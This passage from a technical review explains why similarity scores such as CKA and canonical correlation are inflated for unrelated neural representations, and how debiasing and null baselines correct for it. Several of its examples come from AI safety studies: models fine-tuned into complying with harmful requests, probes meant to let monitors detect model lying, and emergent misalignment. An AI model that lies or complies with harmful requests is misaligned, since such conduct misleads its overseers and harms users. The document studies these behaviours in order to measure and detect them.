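# Finite-sample bias and missing null baselines in interpretability similarity claims

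## Similarity scores, sample size and the need for a baseline

Interpretability research tries to explain what a trained neural network does by examining its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Many findings in the field rest on a similarity score, such as findings that two networks represent the same inputs alike, that a layer carries a concept, or that two sets of directions coincide. Most such scores run from 0 to 1, and unrelated data often score above 0, although a reader will expect 0. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, compared a table of random numbers with 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns to other random tables with the same number of rows. When the second table also has 1,024 columns, the standard form of centered kernel alignment (CKA), one of the most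 widely used scores, is about 0.5, while a corrected form stays at 0.

### What the scores compare

To study a layer, a researcher feeds n inputs to the network and records the layer's activations in an n × d representation matrix, with one row per input and one column per dimension. The architecture fixes the layer's width d, which is usually in the thousands in current language models. The researcher chooses the sample size n, but suitable inputs may be scarce. When two networks process the same inputs, row i of each matrix corresponds to the same input, even if the widths differ.

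CKA turns each matrix into an n × n table of similarities between inputs and measures how closely the two tables agree. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used it to locate what they call safety-decision layers. They had found that fine-tuning two Qwen2.5 models on harmless reasoning data made the models comply with harmful requests more often. They used CKA to measure how far each layer's activations had moved on harmful prompts and on harmless ones, then picked the layers where the ratio between the two measurements peaked. The harmful set holds 300 prompts and the models are 2,048 and 3,584 dimensions wide, so the activation matrices for that set have roughly seven and twelve times as many columns as rows.

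Canonical correlation analysis searches for weighted sums of each matrix's columns that correlate as strongly as possible with each other, then for further pairs, and the similarity score averages the correlations it finds. SVCCA, a common variant, first discards directions of low variance. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) used SVCCA in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* to argue that different language models arrange their features in similar ways. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few directions, or features, from a large learned dictionary. In this study, the rows of the matrices are features, paired across models by how often they fire together, so n is the number of feature pairs.

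A probe is a small classifier that predicts a label from activations, and its score is its accuracy or a related measure. Claims that a monitor could catch a model lying depend on such scores. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes to detect spam and dishonest answers with as few as 1 to 10 positive examples, alongside hundreds or thousands of negative ones.

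Overlap scores measure how much two sets share, whether the sets contain nearest neighbours of an input, features in a list or directions in a subspace. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) uses subspace overlap to study emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad advice can make a model misbehave on unrelated questions. Nadaf gave a model the same text attributed to a reckless speaker and to a careful one, and extracted the four main directions in which the two readings differed in each of four topic domains. The resulting subspaces overlap at 0.513 on a scale from 0 (orthogonal) to 1 (identical), which Nadaf takes as a sign of one shared "persona" structure that exists before any harmful fine-tuning.

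### Why unrelated data score above zero

A similarity score computed from n inputs estimates the value that unlimited data would give. Its bias is the difference between that value and the score's average over many draws of n inputs. Its variance measures how widely the score scatters around its own average. Using more random seeds or model pairs narrows the error bars, which describe variance, but doesn't change the bias. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), for instance, compares 14 language models by CKA and reports averages over all 91 pairs with confidence intervals. An average with a narrow interval can still have a large bias. The paper also reports permutation tests, which can reveal such a bias if they shuffle the pairing of inputs.

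The simplest case has two columns of n independent numbers. Their correlation r averages 0 because positive and negative values cancel. The squared correlation r² is never negative, so its values cannot cancel, and they average 1/(n−1). If we subtract the mean from each column and rescale both to length 1, r is the cosine of the angle between two unit vectors in a space of n−1 dimensions, because subtracting the mean removes one dimension. If we choose axes so that the first vector lies along one of them, r is the second vector's coordinate on that axis. The second vector's squared coordinates sum to 1, so if it points in a random direction, each averages 1/(n−1). The average r² is therefore 0.1 with 11 samples and 0.001 with 1,001.

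The same reasoning applies to any score that cannot be negative. If its true value is 0, it can average 0 only by being exactly 0 in every sample, so any variation between samples biases it upward. This bias hardly matters for a single pair of columns, but it adds up over the many pairs in wide matrices. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that for two independent matrices of standardised noise, with widths d₁ and d₂, the squared covariances between columns sum to d₁d₂/(n−1) on average. When both widths are 1, this is the 1/(n−1) above. When both matrices have 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, about a million squared covariances, averaging just under 0.001 each, sum to about 1,025, which after normalisation gives the 0.5 in the opening example.

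Taking the highest of many scores can give a positive average even when the individual scores can be negative. Suppose there are 101 samples and 100 columns unrelated to a label. Each column's correlation with the label scatters around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, but the highest of the hundred averages about 0.25. Canonical correlation takes the maximum over every possible weighted sum of columns. Training a probe involves a similar search. A probe with more dimensions than examples can usually fit whatever labels it is given, which makes its training accuracy worthless. Tyagi and Heimersheim score their probes on held-out data by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. A useless probe has an average AUC of 0.5.

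Choosing which held-out results to report can reintroduce selection bias. Gröger and colleagues note that researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the maximum, which rises with the number of layers even when the networks share nothing. Tyagi and Heimersheim fix one layer per model, but they average the gains from training with extra negative examples over the five probe types with the highest AUC. The resulting inflation is probably small because each result is based on ten random seeds.

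The bias does not generally cancel when comparing which of two things is more similar to a third, because it depends on n and d and on how many directions the data actually occupy. Murphy and colleagues compared image networks with brain scans of people looking at 720 pictures. The brain regions ranged from 60 to 1,104 measured points, and when they replaced the recordings with random numbers, standard CKA still gave some regions higher scores than others because of their size. Zhu and colleagues' ratio is subject to a milder form of this problem if they used the standard estimator. In that case, inflation shrinks the measured movement on both harmful and harmless prompts, but not necessarily by the same factor.

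### What each kind of null can rule out

Researchers can interpret a similarity score by comparing it with the score that would arise if the claimed relationship did not exist. The assumption that it does not exist is the null hypothesis, and the score under that assumption is the null baseline. Gröger and colleagues call a similarity score "uninterpretable without a baseline". If a researcher can generate many null scores, the p-value is roughly the share of them that are at least as high as the observed score.

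Lan and colleagues compared features in two Gemma models, and the lower of two similarity scores had the better support. The SVCCA score was 0.39 for features about countries and 0.30 for features about nature. The country group has only 21 feature pairs. Randomly shuffling the pairings gives an average score of 0.17, and the p-value is 0.07. The nature group has 51 pairs, a shuffled average of 0.11 and a p-value of 0.01. For 228 pairs about time, the shuffled average is only 0.06.

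There are several ways to make a relationship absent, however, and they leave different rival explanations standing.

| Null | What the researcher does | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled pairing or labels | Scrambles which row goes with which row or label, leaving the data otherwise intact | Is there any relationship across samples at all? |
| Random directions | Swaps the direction, subspace or dictionary for a random one of the same size | Do these directions matter, or would any do? |
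| Untrained network | Repeats the analysis on the same architecture with random weights | Did training produce the result? |
| Matched control | Repeats the analysis with a rival property, everything else equal | Is it this property, or something that comes along with it? |

*What Would Falsify It?* (2026), which concerns claims about how models explain their own answers, uses the first two baselines together. Refitting a direction to shuffled answer options shows what the fitting procedure produces on its own. A random direction shows whether any typical direction would move the model's output, and the paper draws it with the same covariance as the real activations. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) uses a plain Gaussian direction, which is a weaker baseline because much of it falls where activations barely vary. The real persona vectors had effects three to ten times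 as large. The paper's second control, vectors built from real activations with shuffled labels, partly makes up for this weakness, and the real vectors had larger effects than those too.

A similarity score can pass the shuffling test even when training contributed nothing to it. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) measured how far image networks share the same dimensions, and set every score below the 95th percentile of a permutation null to zero. Untrained networks still averaged 0.223 when compared with one another, because they respond to the images in similar ways even without training.

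A different test compares a trained network with an untrained one. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) reports corrected CKA of 0.01 to 0.06 between three trained image networks and random networks of the same design, and 0.90 to 0.94 between a trained network and a copy with altered weights that computes exactly the same function. This shows that the score can distinguish related networks from unrelated ones. As the paper notes, the result does not show whether an untrained network and its altered copy would also score 0.90 or higher.

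Matched controls take the most thought because the researcher has to specify a rival explanation. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) compares groups of features chosen for a concept with random groups of the same size and distribution across layers, so that only the link to the concept differs. For lie detection, *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) inserted responses that assert nothing, so none was a lie. Probes could still identify which instruction the model had received. A high score from such a probe may therefore reflect the instruction to lie rather than the lie itself.

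### Biased estimators, missing baselines and weak baselines

Critics of similarity scores tend to conflate three problems that need different fixes. One is that standard CKA is a biased estimator on wide matrices, so its average is wrong. A corrected formula or many more samples will fix this.

A missing baseline is a gap in the report, and it can occur even with a good estimator. In Murphy and colleagues' brain data, the corrected CKA values are small, and readers can tell them from noise only because the shuffled values reported with them are at zero. Some scores have a chance level above zero even when they are estimated without error. If two unrelated networks each list the 10 nearest neighbours of every input among 1,024, the lists will share just under 1% of their members, by the formula k/(n−1) that Gröger and colleagues derive for k neighbours. A biased score is still usable when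 it is reported with a suitable baseline, as Lan and colleagues' SVCCA scores are.

The third fault is a correctly computed baseline that is too weak for the claim. In an example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), probes for sentiment on the language model BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer. No layer did significantly better than probes on 100 randomly re-initialised copies of BERT, although the later layers showed an upward trend. Presumably the words of a film review reveal its sentiment, and random layers preserve enough of that information for a probe to detect it. Random guessing is a fair baseline for the claim that sentiment can be decoded from the activations, but the claim that BERT has learned to compute sentiment needs the random network as its baseline. The paper classifies the two problems separately, as estimation error and as a mismatch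 between the quantity measured and the claim.

Feature dictionaries have the same problem. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning changes the relations among sparse-autoencoder features far more than a change of random seed does, by 15.9 standard deviations. A random dictionary of the same size and sparsity gave 16.4. Fine-tuning therefore leaves a detectable trace, but the trace isn't evidence about the trained features. The paper reaches this conclusion itself and notes that it tried only one random dictionary. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cites controls that freeze or constrain part of the autoencoder and still score 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders.

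More data will not fix a weak baseline. It lowers the p-value, which makes the wrong comparison look more decisive. A large ratio to chance can have a similar effect. Nadaf's persona overlap of 0.513 is 657 times the value for random subspaces, which is 4/5,120, or 0.00078. But the random value is tiny because the model is wide, and almost any consistent contrast would exceed it. Subspaces for writing style, extracted in the same way, overlap across domains at 0.801, about 1,025 times chance. Nadaf's case for a distinct persona structure rests instead on matched controls, in which the shared persona directions overlap the shared style directions at 0.182 and the shared topic directions at 0.097, both under a limit of 0.30 fixed in advance. The 0.182 overlap with style is still over a hundred times its random baseline of 0.0016, and Nadaf accordingly grants that the persona structure has a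 stylistic component.

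## Why CKA is positive for unrelated representations, and how debiasing corrects it

When two unrelated tables of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns score 0.5 on standard CKA, nearly all of that score comes from the small share of terms that compare each input with itself. The size of the bias and the corrections for it can be derived from this with little more than arithmetic.

### From activations to a score

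Let X and Y be the representation matrices of two networks for the same n inputs, with d₁ and d₂ columns. CKA first subtracts from each column its average over the inputs, so that a constant offset in a neuron's activity does not count as similarity. Multiplying the centered X by its own transpose gives the n × n Gram matrix K, whose entry Kᵢⱼ is the dot product of the centered representations of inputs i and j. A large positive entry means that the network represents the two inputs similarly. L is the corresponding matrix for Y. Other similarity functions, or kernels, can replace the dot product, but most researchers use the dot product version, called linear CKA.

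The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) multiplies the two tables entry by entry and adds up the products:

HSIC(K, L) = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / (n − 1)²

The sum is large when the pairs of inputs that are similar in one network are also similar in the other. It also grows when all activations grow, so CKA divides it by the HSIC of each table with itself:

CKA = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L))

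The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes the result as the cosine of the angle between the two centered tables when each is treated as one long vector. For Gram matrices this cosine is never negative, so the score runs from 0 to 1. Rotating a network's axes or rescaling all its activations leaves CKA unchanged. Stretching some directions more than others changes CKA but not canonical correlations.

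As Gröger and colleagues point out, linear CKA on centered data has the same formula as the RV coefficient, which Robert and Escoufier introduced in 1976 as a squared correlation for whole tables. Several results about chance levels therefore predate the 2019 paper by Kornblith and colleagues that made CKA popular for neural networks.

### Every input resembles itself

If we group the HSIC sum by columns instead of inputs, it is the sum of the squared covariances between every column of X and every column of Y. When X and Y are independent, standardised noise, each of these d₁d₂ squared covariances averages 1/(n − 1), as does the squared correlation of two unrelated columns, so the sum averages d₁d₂/(n − 1).

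Grouping by inputs shows where this total comes from. Suppose both tables hold noise with 4,096 columns. The dot product of two different inputs varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 64, the square root of 4,096. The dot product of an input with itself is its squared length, which is close to 4,096. In the HSIC sum, the products for different inputs are positive about as often as negative, so they nearly cancel. The n products on the diagonal cannot cancel, because squared lengths are positive in both networks whatever the networks compute. These products contribute (n − 1)/n of the average total, or 99.9% at n = 1,024. The small remainder comes from centering.

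Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, trace the bias to terms that pair an input with itself. HSIC is defined as an average over two independently chosen inputs, but n of the n² terms in the double sum use the same input twice. Their weight falls as 1/n, so unlimited data would remove them, but at ordinary sample sizes they still dominate because each one is so large.

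The diagonal inflates the denominator of CKA as well. For noise, K has n diagonal entries whose squares are about d₁², and nearly n² other entries whose squares average d₁. L has the same structure with d₂. Putting the diagonal total nd₁d₂ over the square root of the product of these two sums, and cancelling a factor of n, gives almost exactly the approximation that Smilde and colleagues derived for the RV coefficient in 2009 and that Murphy and colleagues quote:

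average CKA ≈ d₁d₂ / √((d₁² + (n + 1)d₁)(d₂² + (n + 1)d₂))

When both widths equal d, this simplifies to d/(d + n + 1). With 1,024 inputs, noise scores 0.06 at 64 columns, 0.50 at 1,024 columns and 0.80 at 4,096 columns. With 100 inputs and 4,096 columns, it scores 0.98, which a reader could easily mistake for near-identity. Lowering the chance score at that width to 0.01 would take about 405,000 inputs. If only one table gets wider, the score levels off below 1, at about 0.71 when the other table has as many columns as rows.

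The inflation also affects representations that really are similar. Gröger and colleagues construct pairs of representations that share part of their signal, so that unlimited data would give a CKA of ρ², where ρ is the shared fraction. They prove that, for a fixed number of inputs, the measured score approaches 1 as the width grows. Working out the averages for their construction gives a score of roughly (d + nρ²)/(d + n) for n inputs and width d. This is a weighted average of the true value and 1, with weight d/(d + n) on 1. With 1,024 inputs and a true CKA of 0.25, the measured score is about 0.29 at width 64 and 0.85 at width 4,096. A width-64 pair with a true CKA of 0.5 would score only 0.53, so standard CKA would wrongly rank it below the width-4,096 pair.

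### Effective dimension counts, not width

Zhu and colleagues' study of safety-decision layers used 300 harmful prompts and widths of 2,048 and 3,584, for which this formula gives chance levels of 0.87 and 0.92, respectively. But the formula assumes noise that varies equally in every direction, while in real activations a few directions often account for most of a layer's variance.

The participation ratio (PR), or effective dimension, measures how evenly the variance is spread. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the principal directions, then

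PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

When D directions carry equal variance and the rest carry none, PR equals D. When one direction carries half the variance of a 4,096-dimensional layer and the other 4,095 share the rest equally, PR is just under 4. We can compute PR from the Gram matrix, without finding the principal directions, by squaring the sum of its diagonal and dividing by the sum of all its squared entries.

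Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, prove that if one network's rows are shuffled in every possible way, the average of linear CKA is exactly

√(PR₁ · PR₂) / (n − 1)

The result needs no assumption about how the activations are distributed. Shuffling only rearranges the entries of L, so the denominator of CKA stays fixed and only the numerator varies. Write tr L for the sum of L's diagonal. Across shuffles, each diagonal position receives every diagonal entry equally often, so its average is tr L/n. Centering makes every row of L sum to zero, so the off-diagonal entries sum to −tr L, and each off-diagonal position averages −tr L/(n(n − 1)). K's diagonal entries likewise sum to tr K and its off-diagonal entries to −tr K. Multiplying each of these sums by the matching average from L and adding the products gives an expected numerator of tr K · tr L/(n − 1). Dividing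 by the Frobenius norms of K and L turns each trace into the square root of a PR. Shi and colleagues credit the RV version of this result to work from 1995, so the exact chance level of linear CKA was published 24 years before CKA became popular.

Two layers with an effective dimension of 20 therefore have a chance-level CKA of 20/1,023, or 0.02, with 1,024 inputs and 20/99, or 0.20, with 100 inputs, however wide the layers are. Isotropic noise with 4,096 columns would score 0.80 with 1,024 inputs and 0.98 with 100.

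The PR in this formula is measured on the n inputs, so it cannot exceed n − 1 and is usually lower than it would be with unlimited data. For Gaussian data with a true effective dimension of γ, the chance level is about γ/(γ + n), which is the earlier formula with effective dimension in place of width. Isotropic noise scores so high because its effective dimension equals its width.

An effective dimension of 20 is not a safe default for language models. Shi and colleagues compared four families of language models with 17 vision transformers on 1,024 image-caption pairs. In the BLOOMZ family, the effective dimension of the first two layers was 134 in the smallest model and between 242 and 249 in the models with at least 1.7 billion parameters. The highest chance level over all pairs of layers averaged 0.18 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-1 model and 0.22 for the 30-billion-parameter one.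 Averages over 500 actual shuffles typically agreed with the formula to within about 0.1%. These chance levels are far below those of isotropic noise at these models' widths, but they could account for a good part of a raw score of 0.3 or 0.4.

Studies seem to disagree on whether width matters for real networks. Gröger and colleagues compared vision models that differ only in width, on a fixed set of 1,024 images, and found that a high quantile of the shuffled scores rose with total width (correlation 0.88). Shi and colleagues reduced every model to its 128 main directions and found that the trend of chance-corrected CKA with model size hardly changed. The exact formula reconciles the two findings. Width has no effect of its own, but wider models of one family may well spread their variance over more directions. Preprocessing can also spread the variance. For example, clipping extreme activations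 stops a few dimensions from carrying most of it, so the effective dimension has to be measured after any such step.

### Removing the diagonal

The bias comes from the diagonals of the Gram matrices, so the obvious fix is to set them to zero. Smilde and colleagues' modified RV coefficient (RV2) does this and then takes the same cosine as before. When Murphy and colleagues compared random tables with 1,024 rows, both RV2 and debiased CKA stayed at zero.

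Deleting the diagonal of a centered table still leaves some bias. Centering makes each row sum to zero, so once the large positive diagonal entry is removed, the remaining entries average slightly below zero, at about −d/n. This happens in both tables, so the products of their corresponding entries are positive on average. For Gaussian noise with 4,096 columns, the resulting score is a negligible 0.004 with 1,024 inputs, but about 0.29 with 100 inputs, down from 0.98 before the diagonal was deleted.

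A complete correction has to handle centering and the diagonal together. Song and colleagues derived one in 2007. Written out for uncentered tables, HSIC consists of three averages. One multiplies the similarity of two inputs in one table by their similarity in the other. From this HSIC subtracts twice an average over three inputs, in which the two similarities have one input in common, and then adds an average over four inputs, in which they have none in common. The standard formula lets the inputs in each average coincide. Song and colleagues allow only distinct inputs, so their estimator needs at least four. Let Rᵢ be the total of row i of K without its diagonal entry, let S be the sum of all these row totals, and let R′ᵢ and S′ be the same quantities for L. Then

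unbiased HSIC = [Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ − 2 Σ RᵢR′ᵢ/(n − 2) + SS′/((n − 1)(n − 2))] / (n(n − 3))

where the first sum runs over pairs of different inputs. Averaged over many samples, this gives the value that unlimited data would give.

Székely and Rizzo published an equivalent recipe in 2014 that is easier to picture, called U-centering. It replaces each off-diagonal entry of K by

uᵢⱼ = Kᵢⱼ − Rᵢ/(n − 2) − Rⱼ/(n − 2) + S/((n − 1)(n − 2))

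and sets the diagonal to zero. Ordinary centering also subtracts row and column averages and adds back the overall average, but it includes the diagonal and divides by n and n². With the new divisors, the off-diagonal entries of each row sum to exactly zero, so the slight negative average that spoils the modified RV coefficient disappears. Multiplying two U-centered tables entry by entry, adding up and dividing by n(n − 3) gives Song and colleagues' estimator.

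Debiased CKA, which Kornblith and colleagues added in an updated version of their paper, uses this estimator in both the numerator and the denominator of the CKA formula. It is the cosine between two U-centered tables. Its average over all shuffles is exactly zero because averaging a U-centered table over every reordering of the inputs makes all its off-diagonal entries equal. The rows still sum to zero, so those entries must all be zero.

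Székely and Rizzo's bias-corrected distance correlation is computed the same way, but from the distances between inputs instead of their dot products. It can respond to nonlinear relationships that linear CKA misses. Using squared distances would give debiased linear CKA again, because the squared distance between two inputs is Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ and U-centering removes the terms that depend on only one input. The argument for a zero average uses only the zero diagonal and zero row sums, so it also applies to distance correlation. Murphy and colleagues prefer debiased CKA to the modified RV coefficient because debiased CKA works with any kernel, while the modified coefficient is limited to dot products.

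### What the correction costs in noise

Debiased CKA ranges from −1 to 1, and its scores can average zero only if some are negative. HSIC cannot be negative with unlimited data, so a negative score is sampling error around a true value at or near zero, not a sign that two networks represent inputs in opposite ways. Rounding negative scores up to zero reintroduces a positive bias, which is roughly 0.4 standard deviations if the scores are close to normally distributed.

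Shi and colleagues prove that the variance of debiased CKA under shuffling is exactly 2/(n(n − 3)), regardless of width or effective dimension. An n × n symmetric table with a zero diagonal has n(n − 1)/2 free entries, and requiring each of the n rows to sum to zero leaves n(n − 3)/2. Debiased CKA is therefore the cosine between two directions in a space with n(n − 3)/2 dimensions. As with the squared correlation of two columns, the average squared cosine for unrelated directions is one over the number of dimensions, which is 2/(n(n − 3)).

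| Inputs (n) | Variance of debiased CKA under shuffling | Standard deviation | Standard CKA of noise with 4,096 columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.999 |
| 20 | 0.0059 | 0.077 | 0.995 |
| 100 | 0.00021 | 0.014 | 0.98 |
| 1,024 | 0.0000019 | 0.0014 | 0.80 |

Debiasing removes the bias in CKA but not the noise from small samples. With four inputs, debiased CKA is unbiased under shuffling but useless, because unrelated networks routinely score 0.7 or −0.7. With 20 inputs, a score of 0.1 is hardly distinguishable from zero. With 1,024 inputs, the noise is negligible compared with the bias that the correction removes.

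The variance is the same for all representations, but the shape of the distribution differs. When each table has only one column, debiased CKA is approximately the squared correlation minus its chance value, and squared correlations have a long upper tail. About 5% of shuffles then give values more than two standard deviations above zero, compared with about 2% for a normal distribution. A rule of thumb based on two standard deviations is therefore too lenient when one or two directions dominate the representations.

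Debiased CKA is now the main measure in some interpretability work. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) studied how to condense a language model's activations over many tokens into one vector per input. They gave Qwen3-14B 1,024 image captions, told it to imagine each scene, and compared its final-layer activations with a vision model's embeddings of the images. Averaging over generated tokens gave a debiased CKA of 0.410, and averaging over prompt tokens gave 0.184. Both scores are more than a hundred null standard deviations above zero, so chance similarity explains neither. With standard CKA, the comparison between them would have been in doubt, because the two kinds of average may differ in effective dimension and therefore in chance level. However, the null standard deviation is not an error bar for the gap between the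 scores, because scores around 0.4 vary differently from scores around zero.

### When the columns are a sample too

Debiasing treats the inputs as a sample from a larger set but treats the columns as fixed. In neuroscience the columns are also a sample, because an electrode array records a few hundred sites out of many millions of neurons. Chun and colleagues show that debiased CKA is too low on average when the columns are sampled.

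The cause mirrors the diagonal problem. HSIC with unlimited features averages over pairs of independently chosen neurons. The numerator of CKA pairs neurons from one population with neurons from the other, so no neuron meets itself. The denominator compares each population with itself, and there every recorded neuron also pairs with itself. These self-pairs inflate the denominator and shrink the score. If γ₁ and γ₂ are the effective dimensions of the full populations and d₁ and d₂ the numbers of recorded neurons, then approximately

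debiased CKA ≈ true CKA / √((1 + (γ₁ − 1)/d₁)(1 + (γ₂ − 1)/d₂))

The approximation assumes that the neurons have equal variance and that the HSIC estimates are not too noisy. With 200 neurons recorded from each of two identical populations of effective dimension 300, debiased CKA is about 0.40 instead of 1, and using more inputs does not correct this.

Their own estimator averages only over distinct inputs and, when it compares a population with itself, only over distinct neurons. It requires the raw activations, because the entries of a Gram matrix are already sums over neurons. When two populations share no neurons, its HSIC estimate is identical to Song and colleagues', so only the denominator of CKA changes. The HSIC estimate is unbiased, but the CKA computed from it keeps a small bias because a ratio of unbiased estimates is not unbiased. Averaging the HSIC estimates over N independent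 repetitions reduces that bias in proportion to 1/N.

In simulations with two perfectly aligned populations, the new estimator recovered the true value of 1 even with few neurons, while debiased CKA followed the curve that the approximation predicts. A harder test used recordings from the visual cortex of two monkeys, with about 1,000 electrodes in each. Chun and colleagues split the electrodes within one brain area into two separate sets, which should agree almost perfectly. Standard and debiased CKA were both far too low and rose with the number of electrodes, while the new estimator stayed close to 1. When comparing the two animals, the new estimator gave about 0.6 for V1, an early visual area, 0.45 for the intermediate area V4 and 0.3 for the late area IT.

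Those figures change how to interpret comparisons between brains and networks. Late layers of two image networks, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, match IT less well than early layers match V1. But the two monkeys also match each other less well in IT than in V1, by a similar factor, so relative to the agreement between monkeys, the networks do about equally well in all three areas. For V4 and IT, neither standard nor debiased CKA had stabilized even when the analysis used every available electrode.

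Murphy and colleagues found that debiased CKA returns zero for random matrices of any width, and took this to mean that it no longer depends on the number of features. Chun and colleagues also dispute this interpretation, arguing that the score is zero because debiased CKA corrects for the sampling of inputs, and that it is independent of feature count only when the true similarity is zero. Having too few features scales the score down, which leaves a score of zero unchanged. Their formula supports this argument, and may also help explain the low debiased scores in Murphy and colleagues' brain data. Murphy and colleagues suspected the limited set of 720 images, but having too few images mainly makes debiased CKA noisier, whereas having too few recorded features would lower it.

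Gröger and colleagues, however, found a setting in which Chun and colleagues' estimator does not remove the effect of width. They simulated tables with 1,024 rows and independent columns, and varied the number of columns. When the tables shared a signal, the estimator stayed near its maximum at every width. This was far above debiased CKA and a shuffling-based correction, which agreed closely with each other. Without a signal, the estimator scattered widely around zero. Gröger and colleagues conclude that it corrects for dependence between columns, which their data lacked, but not for the inflation from width.

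The two groups may be estimating different quantities. Chun and colleagues want the CKA of an unlimited population of features. Noise that is independent across columns averages out of the Gram matrix as the number of columns grows. If the representations share a signal, only that signal is left in the limit, and the CKA is close to 1. If there is no signal, almost nothing is left, and the estimator divides one near-zero number by another, which would explain the scatter. Debiased CKA treats the noise in each column as part of the representation and gives a lower score.

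The right treatment depends on whether the columns are the whole representation or a sample from a larger one. A language model's layer is complete, since the next layer takes exactly those d numbers as input, noise included, so debiased CKA suits it. Even if one treats the layer as a sample from a hypothetical wider one, the correction at width 4,096 is only about 0.5% for an effective dimension of 20 and 6% for one of 250. A few hundred neurons or sparse-autoencoder features picked from a much larger set are more like a neuroscientist's electrode recordings, and debiased CKA can be expected to understate the agreement.

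## Canonical correlation scores when dimensions approach the sample size

Standard CKA has a modest chance level on many real layers because a few directions carry most of each layer's variance. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) ignores how much variance a direction carries, so its scores for unrelated layers depend on the layers' full widths. These scores become perfect when the wider layer has about as many dimensions as there are inputs.

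### Layers as subspaces

Each neuron's column in a centered representation matrix is a vector in a space of n − 1 dimensions. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) treats a layer as the subspace spanned by its neurons' vectors, which is the set of all weighted sums of those vectors. Two layers that process the same inputs give two subspaces of the same space. The dimensions of these subspaces are the layers' widths, d₁ ≤ d₂, provided that no column in either layer's matrix is a weighted sum of the others.

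CCA picks one unit vector from each subspace so that the angle between them is as small as possible. The cosine of that angle is the largest canonical correlation. CCA then repeats the search among vectors perpendicular to those already picked, which gives d₁ correlations between 0 and 1, where d₁ is the dimension of the smaller subspace. Bykhovskaya and Gorin (2024), in *Canonical Correlation Analysis*, trace the idea to Jordan in 1875 and Hotelling in 1936. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) lists two standard summary scores, the mean of the correlations and the mean of their squares.

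Applying an invertible linear map to a layer's neurons does not change the subspace they span, so the canonical correlation score stays the same. Raghu and colleagues wanted this property because it lets them compare networks whose neurons do not correspond one to one. Adjusting the next layer's weights can also undo such a map, so the network can still compute the same function.

Raghu and colleagues' method, SVCCA, reduces each layer's dimensions before running CCA. It keeps just enough principal directions to explain a fixed share of the layer's variance, usually 99%, and discards the rest as noise. It then runs CCA on the remaining directions and reports the mean correlation. In one test, Raghu and colleagues projected a 512-neuron layer onto the 25 leading directions that SVCCA found, and the network classified images almost as accurately as before.

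Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, replaced the plain mean of the canonical correlations with a weighted mean. They had noticed that many canonical correlations between a layer and its final state kept changing long after the network's accuracy had settled, and concluded that the corresponding directions were mostly noise. Their score, PWCCA, weights each correlation by the sum of the absolute dot products between the corresponding canonical vector of one layer and all of that layer's neurons, so directions that account for more of the layer's activity get more weight. Gröger and colleagues instead use the sum of the absolute values of the canonical vector's entries, citing the reference code, so scores published as PWCCA may not all be comparable.

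### Perfect scores for unrelated layers

Two different planes through the origin in three-dimensional space always share a line. More generally, subspaces of dimension d₁ and d₂ in a space of n − 1 dimensions share at least d₁ + d₂ − (n − 1) dimensions. Each shared dimension produces a canonical correlation of exactly 1, because a vector in both subspaces makes an angle of zero with itself. With 1,001 inputs and two unrelated layers of width 600, at least 200 of the 600 correlations equal 1.

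When the wider layer reaches n − 1 dimensions, its subspace fills the whole space and contains the other layer's subspace, so all d₁ correlations equal 1, as does any weighted average of them. When both widths reach n − 1, the two subspaces are identical. Zhu and colleagues used 300 harmful prompts, so CCA would give a perfect score to any pair of layers in their much wider models. They used CKA, which still varies at that sample size.

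*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) reaches a related conclusion without using probability or counting shared dimensions. If two layers of equal width each span the full n-dimensional sample space, some invertible linear map turns the first layer's matrix into the second's. A score that such maps leave unchanged must therefore give both layers the same value in a comparison with any third layer, even if one is trained and the other consists of random numbers.

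This argument applies to every score with the invariance, but it doesn't determine the common value or what happens at smaller widths. The dimension count applies only to CCA. It shows that the common value is 1 and that some canonical correlations are forced to equal 1 at much smaller widths, once the two widths together exceed n − 1.

Kornblith and colleagues also object to canonical correlation's invariance to invertible linear transformations. Gradient descent learns first along the directions of highest variance, and networks trained from different starting points have similar leading principal components. A score that ignores variance discards this information. Adding more inputs would eventually resolve the sample-size objection, but not this one.

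One test of the scores used ten image networks with the same ten-layer design, trained from different starting points. Each layer of one network ought to be most similar to the layer in the same position in another, and guessing would find that layer about 10% of the time. Mean CCA found it 1.4% of the time, SVCCA 9.9%, PWCCA 11.1% and linear CKA 99.3%. Averaging squared correlations instead raised CCA to 10.6% and SVCCA to 15.1%. On transformer encoders, whose layers all have the same width, every score did better than guessing. Width may explain part of this contrast, because a chance level that rises with width favours wide layers, and equal widths remove that advantage.

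### Chance levels below saturation

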